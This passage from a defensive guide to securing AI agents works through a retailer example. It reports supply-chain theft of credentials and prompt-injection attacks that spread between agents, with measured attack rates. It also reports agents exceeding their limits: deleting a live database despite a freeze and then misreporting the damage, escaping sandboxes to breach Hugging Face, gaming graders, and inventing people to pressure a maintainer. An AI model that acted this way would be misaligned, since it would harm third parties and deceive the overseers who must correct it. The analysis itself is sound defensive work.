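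As with postmark-mcp, downloads are a weak measure of the number of victims. FutureSearch's count includes 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7, whose malicious code ran only in programs that loaded the proxy. But one infected build server could expose a whole company's credentials.

LiteLLM reached so many systems because other packages depend on it. Help Net Security names CrewAI, DSPy and Microsoft GraphRAG among the agent frameworks that use it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a direct dependency, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. The total excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only indirectly. A gateway such as LiteLLM is also an unusually good target for theft because it holds keys for several model providers.

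### Checking who was responsible

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The campaign also spread through packages on npm and tools from the security company Checkmarx. On 27 March, it reached Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Aqua Security found the group's name inside the Trivy malware. The company acknowledges that somebody else could have put the name there, but considers the attribution plausible because the tools resemble the group's earlier ones.

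According to Help Net Security's summary of an OWASP report, a bot called hackerbot-claw carried out the whole attack without human direction, and users downloaded the bot along with LiteLLM. But PyPI's report describes malware that stole credentials, and doesn't mention a bot.

The confusion seems to come from February, when hackerbot-claw was probing insecure build systems on GitHub. StepSecurity credited the bot with stealing Trivy's token. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* quotes a Trivy maintainer who thought that the bot and the account behind an earlier hostile code submission probably belonged to the same attacker. But *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a record kept by a researcher at the security company Wiz, rejects the link and quotes Aqua's later review, which found that the bot behaved differently from the other activity. The bot's part in the February theft is disputed,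 and the evidence that it published the LiteLLM versions is very weak. The LiteLLM case shows what attackers can do with stolen credentials, but it is a poor example of an attack by an autonomous agent.

### Deciding where code runs

The first decision is where to run each kind of code, based on who could have influenced it.

| Code | Where to run it | Credentials inside | Outbound network |
|---|---|---|---|
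| A fixed program by staff, with checked inputs from the model | Ordinary process with its own account | Only what the program needs | Only the services it calls |
| Code the model writes from trusted material | Container | None | None |
| Code the model writes after reading strangers' text, or code from strangers | Virtual machine, deleted after the task | None, or one narrow token that expires with the task | None, or a short list of addresses |
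| Releases and changes to live systems | Separate build system, after a person's review | Issued for that release only | Only the registry and the live system |

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what they steal. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature lets a project's build system obtain a short-lived token instead of storing a permanent one. This would have made the LiteLLM attack harder. FutureSearch argues that it would have prevented the attack, but the compromised scanner shared an environment with the release steps and might have been able to request a token itself. ramimac notes that TeamPCP later ran code inside a victim's release system, which then produced genuine certificates of origin for malicious packages. Builders need to use short-lived credentials and also separate the scanner from the release steps, and LiteLLM now does both.

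Limits on outbound traffic make stolen data harder to send. Blocking unfamiliar addresses would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending data out directly. As a fallback, the Trivy malware used the victim's own GitHub token to create a public repository and upload the data there, which would still have worked if the operator allowed all traffic to GitHub. It is safer to download packages while building the container, then run it with no network access.

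Developers pin Python packages with a lock file, which records a hash for every dependency, including indirect ones. The official LiteLLM container image used pinned dependencies and was not affected by the attack. Developers can pin add-ons to a GitHub build by identifying the exact commit by its hash rather than by a tag, which an attacker can move. A library's lock file protects only the library's own developers, because people who install the library get whatever versions its published requirements allow.

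PyPI also recommends a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore packages published in, say, the last three days. That would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. A cooldown relies on somebody else noticing the attack in time, so it would work less well if everyone waited, though researchers who scan new packages reduce that problem. Like pinning, cooldowns delay fixes, so the operator needs a way to let urgent security updates through.

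### What one stolen token would open

The retailer's developer starts with a container on the assistant's server and copies in the assistant's environment variables, because the program fails without some of them. One variable contains a back-office token that lets its holder read orders, issue refunds and send email. The complaint files contain text from strangers, so the developer has to assume the model could write hostile code.

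Estimating the loss starts with listing everything the token gives access to. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard inventory for agents that records network access, code access and the scope of each credential. The accompanying software compares versions of the inventory, and it correctly identified all 33 test changes, such as broader permissions. That is a fairly easy test, since the software would miss a change that nobody recorded. Datadog Security Labs advises companies hit by the LiteLLM attack to list what the process could fetch on demand as well as what it could read locally. For example, a token that gives access to a password store also gives access to everything the stored passwords protect.

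The table assumes that the retailer takes three days to notice the theft. The refund system allows 20 unreviewed refunds a day, and the email service allows 2,000 messages.

| Loss | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 30,000 records, at £2 each to notify customers and answer questions | £60,000 |
| Refunds below the approval limit | 60 refunds of £60 | £3,600 |
| Fraudulent emails from the retailer's address | 6,000 messages; 30 customers repaid £80 each | £2,400 |
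| Clean-up | 40 hours of staff time at £30 | £1,200 |
| Total | | £67,200 |

The refunds go to customers' original cards, so the thief gains nothing from them, but the retailer still loses the money unless customers return it.

A token that expired after an hour would reduce the refunds to £1,200 and the email losses to £800. The total would fall only to £63,200, because an hour is long enough to copy 30,000 records. Expiry helps more when malware collects credentials for someone to use later. According to ramimac's summary of research by Wiz, TeamPCP tested stolen keys and began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours. A one-hour token might have expired by then.

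Taking the token out of the container saves far more. A separate program can remove customers' names from 400 complaints and copy the complaints into a container with no credentials and no network, inside a small virtual machine that the retailer deletes afterwards. If a tenth of the complaints still contain a name and leak, notifying those 40 customers costs £80 and four hours of clean-up costs £120, for a total loss of £200. The assistant still reads the program's output, so it should treat that output as untrusted text.

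Staff ask many of the same questions every month, and a fixed report could answer those without letting the model write any code.

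## Groups of agents

Some customers ask questions that the retailer's assistant can't answer alone, such as whether a replacement bench is in the warehouse and when a van could bring it. The retailer adds a stock agent and a delivery agent that the assistant can pass work to. The delivery agent also exchanges messages with the courier's agent. Each message enters the receiving agent's context window, and that agent may follow it as an instruction.

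### Arrangements and the channels they add

In one common arrangement, an orchestrator splits a job into parts, sends each part to a worker agent and combines the results the workers send back. Each worker has one channel from the orchestrator and one to it, so a team of n agents, including the orchestrator, has 2(n − 1) one-way channels, or 10 for a team of six. If the workers can also message one another directly, the team has n(n − 1) channels, or 30 for a team of six.

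In other groups, agents work as peers and post to a shared forum. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each, a forum and the same instruction to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were new and valid. A post on such a forum can reach every other agent, including any that join later.

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents a board, direct messages and a shared library while they worked on mathematical problems. Within an hour, some agents found a way to cheat the grader, and the trick spread through the library and direct messages (The Indian Express, *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*). Other agents then used the same channels to warn others and file complaints. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, notes that these objectors lacked the tools to stop the cheating.

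Agents can also belong to different owners. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a trial in which people's personal agents negotiated possible introductions before the people heard about them. The retailer's delivery agent and the courier's agent also act for different owners, and neither company can inspect the other's prompt or know which documents the other's agent has read.

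### Trust between colleagues

The main class of vulnerability in groups of agents is misplaced trust between them. An agent may obey a message from another agent in its group when it would refuse the same text from an outside source. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this to agents exchanging messages in ordinary language, often without proof of who sent them, whether anyone altered them or where their content came from.

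The survey gives the example of a company with three security agents. An attacker hides instructions in the network logs that a detection agent collects. The instructions exaggerate a threat and call for shutting down the whole network. The detection agent passes them to an analysis agent, which misreads them and recommends the shutdown to a policy agent. The policy agent carries it out, since nothing looks suspicious about a recommendation from the agent assigned to make them.

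In Chu's principal trust inversion, text from the environment was given too much authority. Here the text gains authority each time an agent repeats it, because it then carries that agent's role. Repetition can also change the wording, so a filter that looks for typical injection phrases may find nothing in the analysis agent's summary of the log.

A group of agents can also have all three of Meta's risky properties even if no single agent does. The retailer's stock agent reads suppliers' emails, the assistant can open customer records, and the delivery agent can write to the courier. Each agent might pass a review by itself, but an instruction in a supplier's email could reach the assistant, and a customer's address could then reach the courier. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole group, unless ordinary software limits what the agents can pass to one another.

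Training may make some models more willing to cooperate with other agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to reach objectives together. It raises the question of whether outsiders could trick such models into working against their users. This worry seems reasonable, because a model trained with friendly agents gets little practice at refusing hostile ones.

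### Prompts and images that copy themselves

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed in *Here Comes the AI Worm* that an injection could spread between agents without further help from the attacker. They called their demonstration Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. They built email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved relevant ones when drafting a reply.

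The attacker sent an email instructing the model to do something harmful, such as put private details in its reply, and to copy the hostile prompt into that reply. The recipient's assistant stored the reply. When the assistant retrieved it for a later request, the cycle began again without anyone clicking on anything. The researchers tested text and image versions on Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA, an open model. The team later built a detector that caught every worm in its main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages.

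*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with a picture. The team simulated agents that chatted in random pairs. In each pair, one agent picked a picture from its album and asked about it, and the other answered and saved the picture. The team tuned one picture so that agents holding it kept choosing it and produced harmful text. In a simulation with a million agents, the picture reached nearly all of them in about 30 rounds.

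Gu and colleagues also worked out when such a picture spreads. Let c be the share of agents that carry it, β the chance that a carrier passes it on when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

change in c per round ≈ β × c × (1 − c) / 2 − γ × c.

The division by two accounts for a carrier asking the question in only half of its chats. When c is small, the picture spreads if β is more than twice γ and otherwise dies out. A defence can therefore work by making agents forget pictures faster, even if they can't recognise the hostile one. All the agents in the simulation ran copies of the same model, which favoured the attacker because a picture that worked on one worked on the rest.

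Clark describes a prototype virus, built by researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere, that runs an AI model on the computers it infects and uses the model to plan the next infection. Morris II spreads through the victim's own AI assistant, so it doesn't need to break into a computer or bring its own model.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

Both 2024 demonstrations were done in laboratories. In 2026, large numbers of deployed agents began to interact in public. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running a personal agent, and the ClawHub marketplace that Snyk scanned distributes skills for it. Moltbook is a social network where such agents post and reply to one another.

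According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, millions of agents joined Moltbook, where they posted nonsense philosophy and scams, often with people steering them. An agent reading the site therefore can't assume that another agent wrote a given post.

An agent reading Moltbook couldn't rely on the account name to tell who had written a post. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that Moltbook had left its database open. Outsiders could read 35,000 email addresses and the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and could change existing posts. Around the same time, researchers at Simula Research Laboratory found hidden instructions in 506 posts, or 2.6% of those they sampled. These findings are good evidence that people tried to inject instructions into other people's agents. They don't establish how many agents obeyed, or that any instruction copied itself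 across the network as Morris II did.

More controlled studies give a better view of what agents do when strangers can contact them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shwartz, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to a private Discord chat server. Twenty researchers, who could contact agents without owning them, spent two weeks trying to break them. They got agents to obey non-owners and disclose sensitive information, and saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study collected cases but didn't measure how often each failure happens.

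In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a month of activity by thousands of agents on a Moltbook-style site. The agents violated privacy more in multi-turn social exchanges than in single-turn tests. Cisco found the same pattern for jailbreaks of most models, so tests with only one question per agent are likely to underestimate privacy violations.

### Fourteen routes into a team of six

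In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a team of agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator directed agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Their system prompts told them to refuse unauthorised requests. Paul and Nandy listed 14 attack routes and tried 50 hostile texts on each. They counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted scope.

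Four of the six agents committed at least one such violation. Poisoned documents were the most successful route, at 48%, and redefining the user's task was the least successful, at 16%. Some routes exist only in groups of agents. One agent can send another a reply long enough to push the system prompt out of the context window, or format its reply to look like a system message. An attacker can also keep the orchestrator from ending a compromised job.

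Paul and Nandy then tested four defences:

- **Signed messages** carry a cryptographic proof of the sender and a record of every agent that contributed.
- **Boundary filters** check the format and length of each message and look for instructions in what should be data.
- **Tool access by role** prevents an agent from calling tools that its job doesn't need.
- **Traffic monitoring** looks for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences of messages.

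The table gives the attack success rate for each group of routes.

| Where the attack enters | System prompts only | Best single defence | All four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input (3 routes) | 19% | 8.4%, boundary filters | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs (4 routes) | 43% | 9.5%, boundary filters | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4 routes) | 31% | 2.8%, signed messages | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination (3 routes) | 28% | 4.5%, traffic monitoring | 3.4% |

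Paul and Nandy report that the defences together cut overall success from 31.2% to 4.2%. The 31.2% is the average of the second column, weighted by the number of routes. The same calculation for the last column gives 3.2%, not 4.2%, so the paper contains a mistake, though the reduction is large either way.

Other features of the test matter more than that percentage point. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the paper gives the highest rate among the three for each route. The starting rates are therefore higher than an average deployment of those models would show. The 67% figure may also partly reflect which agents were attacked. Only four agents are named as targets of particular routes, while two other routes could target any agent.

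An operator shouldn't expect signed messages to give the same 91% reduction against an agent that an attacker has deceived. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has obeyed a hostile document will sign its next message as usual. Signing does stop an outsider from forging a message, so if the test inserted unsigned text into the channel, signing would block it almost by definition. The record of contributors could also help the recipient notice that the content began in a web page.

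The defended rates probably also underestimate what a persistent attacker could do, because the 50 hostile texts for each route were fixed. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a different defence, for medical systems, against an attacker that rewrote its text up to five times after seeing the answers. In 100 cases on a team of agents, the defence lowered the success rate of one of the attacker's methods from 77% to 31% and of the other from 64% to 27%.

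The defences added 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, a delay few users would notice. False alarms are a bigger problem. The boundary filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of messages, and a typical job involved 15 messages. If the errors are independent, about 30% of legitimate jobs would trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵).

### Does the model matter?

An operator might hope to avoid these controls by choosing a better model. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) argues that this won't help. Its attacks succeeded at similar rates with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, but the rates differed a lot between types of attack. The paper expresses the success of attack k as the chance that a message m from agent i to agent j breaks the rule B that the channel ought to enforce:

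success of attack k = Pr(B_k(m, i, j) fails).

The paper concludes that changing the model leaves the success rate unchanged, since no term in the formula stands for the model. But a model writes m, and if it refuses to pass on a hostile instruction, the rule fails less often. The argument therefore depends on the similar test results, not on the algebra.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) tested one attack on a multi-agent web system in 144 trials, 36 for each of four models, and found large differences between the models. The attack succeeded in most trials for two models, half for a third and none for the fourth. Hardening the prompts helped more than turning on reasoning. Claude-4.6 still visited the attacker's first website in every trial, and without the hardened prompts it always disclosed its role in the team. A subtler attack could use that information in its next step.

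A stronger model can therefore help a good deal, but the lack of a check between agents is still a weakness when an attacker finds text that the model accepts.

### Pressure from other agents

An attacker doesn't always need to hide an instruction. AE Studio, an AI research and software company, tested whether agents would break a rule because other agents asked them to. Coding agents built on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token and was explicitly told not to share it. The solution was available on a forum with 24 other agents, but newcomers were told to hand over the token and asked to run an installation script first.

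The agents posted the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%, according to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*. On an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2% and 0%. When agents were told that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* describes 49 more runs in which the instructions didn't mention the forum. The agents opened it in 80% of runs and signed up in 59%, but only three posted the token and five ran the script.

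The averages combine very different results from individual models. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaked material. Providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a full score.

Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave up the token, and 15 of the 117 that ran the script, told the user without being asked. When asked directly, all 43 in the first group and 109 in the second admitted it. These totals must include other experiments, because 15% and 24% of 181 trials are only about 27 and 43. A simple precaution for operators is to ask the agent at the end of each job whether it shared a credential or ran outside code, and to check the logs as well.

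This was an internal hackathon with an invented forum, and it doesn't isolate the effect of peer pressure. Some agents may have handed over the token to finish the job, since the swarm had something they needed. Neither news report makes clear whether anyone on the ordinary forum also demanded the token. If nobody did, the comparison mainly shows that agents give up more secrets when asked.

*AI agents fall for peer group pressure* (Laurmaa) describes a test by the security company Check Point that separates some of these effects. An agent needed a file from a folder it was not allowed to open. It read a board of updates from ten teammates, all of which the researchers had written in advance. When teammates argued for opening the folder, the violation rate fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When teammates changed course and broke the rule themselves, the rate rose with the number who did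 so, from 44% with none to 98% with eight.

The agent may have treated open persuasion as a warning sign and a teammate's behaviour as information about what was acceptable. Check Point deliberately chose a task on which the agent would break the rule about half the time, so the effect is probably smaller where a rule is clearer. In more than 400 violations, the agent never mentioned a teammate as a reason, so an investigator who read only its explanations would miss the cause.

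The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports similar reasoning in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, where agents continued partly because their peers had begun, though it describes the strength of this effect as unclear.

### When an infection grows

A simple calculation from epidemiology shows when a self-spreading instruction becomes an outbreak. Suppose an infected agent messages r agents that aren't yet infected, and each message infects its reader with probability p. On average, one infected agent then infects

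R = r × p

others. If R is above 1, the number of newly infected agents tends to grow with each generation. If R is below 1, the infection dies out.

If r = 5 and p is Paul and Nandy's overall rate, then R = 5 × 0.312 = 1.56 with only system prompts, and one infected agent would lead to about nine new infections in the fifth generation. With all four defences, R = 5 × 0.042 = 0.21, and an outbreak would reach about 1.3 agents on average, including the first.

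These numbers are illustrative. Paul and Nandy measured how often an attack made an agent exceed its scope, averaged over many routes, not how often one message infects its reader. For an infection to continue, the agent must also copy the instruction into its own messages. This requirement would lower p, but an attacker who adapts could raise it.

The formula is still useful because it shows how strongly R depends on r, the number of contacts. At p = 0.312, an agent that messages three others has an R of 0.94, so limiting each agent to three contacts would stop the outbreak without any filter. With all the defences in place, p is 0.042 and R passes 1 at 24 contacts. A shared board with 100 readers would then give an R of 4.2.

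Outbreaks can also die out by chance in their early stages. With r = 5 and p = 0.312, about 28% would do so even though R is well above 1. If an operator plants one harmless test instruction and it disappears, the group may still be vulnerable, so the operator should repeat the test many times.

### The retailer's three agents

The retailer can start by replacing free text between its agents with fixed forms. The assistant sends the stock agent a product number and a quantity, and receives a number and a date. It sends the delivery agent an order number and a choice of delivery days. Ordinary software rejects anything else. If a supplier's email takes over the stock agent, the agent can still report the wrong stock, which would annoy customers, but it can't send the assistant a sentence about refunds.

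Some work needs free text, such as a note about a customer's narrow gate. The software should label each note with its original source and keep the label when another agent forwards or summarises the note. A note from a customer should never gain a manager's authority because the delivery agent repeated it. Each agent should also have its own credentials. If all three share the back-office token, a deceived delivery agent can issue refunds.

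The retailer should treat the courier's agent like a member of the public. Signed messages stop an impostor from posing as the courier's system and rearranging deliveries, but someone could still deceive the courier's agent itself. The retailer should therefore accept only delivery times and tracking updates from the agent, and send it only the address and contact number for each order.

If one agent becomes infected, restarting it may not help, because another agent may send the instruction back or the restarted agent may load it from memory. The retailer has to pause all three agents and remove the instruction from message queues and stored memories before restarting them. Staff can handle deliveries by telephone in the meantime.

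## Agents that cross boundaries with no outside attacker

In July 2025, an agent did serious damage with no attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, who runs a network for software founders called SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that the data couldn't be restored, and he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

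The agent already had permission to change the live database, so it didn't need to break in. An attacker who hijacked the agent would have wanted the same permission. The freeze was only text in the context window, so it couldn't block any changes. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the service would separate test and live databases, a change that also limits what an attacker could do.

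The formula for theft paths and Meta's Rule of Two are both meant for prompt injection, and neither covers an agent that misuses its permissions while working on an honest request. The formula multiplies by the number of untrusted sources, so an agent that reads only its owner's requests has zero paths. The same agent satisfies the Rule of Two because it has only [B] and [C].

### The attack on Hugging Face

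A year later, agents went well beyond the permissions their operator had given them. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. To see the models' full ability, it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products.

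OpenAI published its findings on 26 August and summarised them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

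The sandboxes separated the agents from one another, but the agents could all reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet. Agents used the server first to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet themselves.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shared them with the other agents. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets.

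When Hugging Face published that disclosure on 16 July, it knew that an AI system had carried out the intrusion but not whose system it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity on its systems, and said so publicly on 21 July.

In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After the package server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders of the response hadn't understood that agents were communicating on a large scale.

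### An attack that gained the agents nothing

Hugging Face's engineers concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had already decided that their tasks were impossible, and they were right about an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a way to produce a correct flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the flag.

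OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks days before they attacked Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks did a lot to bring the agents together. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

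(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when it let them reason for longer.

OpenAI chose the period covered by the independent investigation and agreed on its questions, which did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. It could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the reading and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The count of agents on the board is fairly reliable because it rests on a simple text search, but the account of their motives is less certain.

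### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open.

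The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that they were real, but this never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's calendar showed 2026. An internal research model stopped when it realised that it had compromised a real company, but it had scanned about 9,000 targets by then.

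The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access during a cyber evaluation. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

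| Incident | Setting | Safeguards | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A customer's ordinary project | Normal product, but the agent could change live data | The customer | The customer noticed |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Cyber evaluation, meant to be offline | Product filters and instructions off; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Hugging Face, users of two other services, and OpenAI | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI later traced it to its agents |
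| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Cyber evaluations, wrongly described to the model as offline | Misuse filters and monitoring off; safety training kept | Three organisations, and others that ran the package | Anthropic reviewed old runs |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber evaluation with internet access | Developers' cyber filters off | Open-source maintainers and other people the agents contacted; AISI found no resulting harm | AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data |

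Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten in 122 is about one in 12. Neither rate estimates how often an ordinary agent misbehaves. The difference between them is weak evidence about the models, because AISI gave every agent internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it. AISI's runs also influenced one another, since one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

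### Misconfigured tests, over-eager agents or misalignment

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the model had acceptable aims but wrong information. If misconfigured tests are the main cause, ordinary deployments should have little trouble, because their agents correctly treat the systems they use as real and nobody has asked them to break into anything.

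This explains how Claude got the opportunity better than it explains what Opus 4.7 did after recognising a real company. It also fits the other cases poorly, because AISI's internet connection was intentional and the Replit agent wasn't in a test.

Another reading is that the agents pursued a score too eagerly. Developers call this reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward in a way the developer didn't intend. The concentration of never-solved tasks on the message board supports this reading, as does the view of Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior".

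If over-eagerness is the main cause, an ordinary deployment with its safeguards on should see fewer and smaller incidents, and most should happen when an agent gets stuck. For example, an agent whose refund request fails might try a password it found in an old case file. Giving agents an acceptable way to stop should prevent many of these.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. At AISI, some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. On OpenAI's message board, agents ran experiments to help the others at the risk of failing their own tasks, which is odd behavior for an agent pursuing only its own score.

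The most worrying interpretation is that alignment has failed more widely, and training has produced models that disregard limits they recognise. One agent wrote that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, waited, and went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. This behaviour also began outside cyber tests. In May, an agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to break into the package server to get them. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs, and that training had rewarded some of it.

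If this reading is right, agents will sometimes overstep in ordinary work too, including on tasks they could finish properly. Safeguards will make this rarer but won't eliminate it. One of the METR and Redwood investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post written in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

However, some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, using the instructions and surrounding software from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Behaviour that changes this much with the setting is easier to control than a fixed disposition. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved that monitoring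 with knowledge of the attack, so this is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar incident.

Over-eagerness is probably the best explanation for when agents overstep, and a wider alignment problem explains why recognising a limit so often failed to stop them. These explanations overlap, since OpenAI counts reward hacking as misalignment. For an operator, the main difference is how much the safeguards can be trusted. If one hard task in 12 went wrong without safeguards, as in AISI's runs, and safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold, a company whose agents attempted 1,200 such tasks a day would still have about one incident daily. This is only an illustration, because the failure rate and the reduction come from different models and tests. The retailer's tasks are far easier and should go wrong much less often.

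The law firm Lowenstein cautioned that two disclosures in nine days, from OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't establish an industry pattern. AISI's report followed within a week, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases the same day. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. This is only mildly reassuring, because few customers examine their agents' records as closely as these organisations did.

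### What to add to the map

A map usually lists the operator's own assets, but it also needs to list the third parties that the agent could harm. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's test but still had to rebuild servers and replace credentials. For the retailer, these third parties include the courier, the spare-parts supplier and anyone the assistant can email. The retailer should keep records detailed enough that it can tell them what happened. It can't rely on them to notice an intrusion, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected theirs.

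The map needs more detail on outbound access than it did when stolen data was the only concern. For each route out, it should record who is at the other end and what the agent could do to them. It should include indirect routes, such as an internal server that can reach the internet when the agent can't. The retailer's analysis container has no network access, so it passes this check. The agent that orders spare parts can reach only the supplier's site, but it could still place or cancel orders there.

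The agent's authority also includes any credential it might find. OpenAI's agents weren't given access to Hugging Face, but they used credentials that other people had left exposed. The retailer should search its case files and logs for passwords before its agents can find them.

Finally, the map should name a person who can stop the system, and a deputy. At OpenAI, people saw the warnings but didn't stop the runs, while AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its first alert. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even that is slow compared with the agents, since Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions from a 108-hour period, or roughly 80 every half hour.

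The attack on Hugging Face spread over a weekend, when a small company may have nobody watching. If the retailer's ordering agent makes two requests a minute, it can make 7,560 between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday. A limit of 50 a day, enforced by software the agent can't change, would cap the total at 200. The person on call should be able to revoke the agent's credentials from a phone, without asking the agent to stop.

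That person may also need help reading the logs. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own servers. The retailer has no such servers, so it should arrange in advance for help from a security firm that does.

The retailer can also give its agents an acceptable way to fail. After two failed attempts, the ordering agent should hand the job to an employee, and the retailer should count the handoff as a correct result when it measures the agent's performance.

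## Testing a deployment

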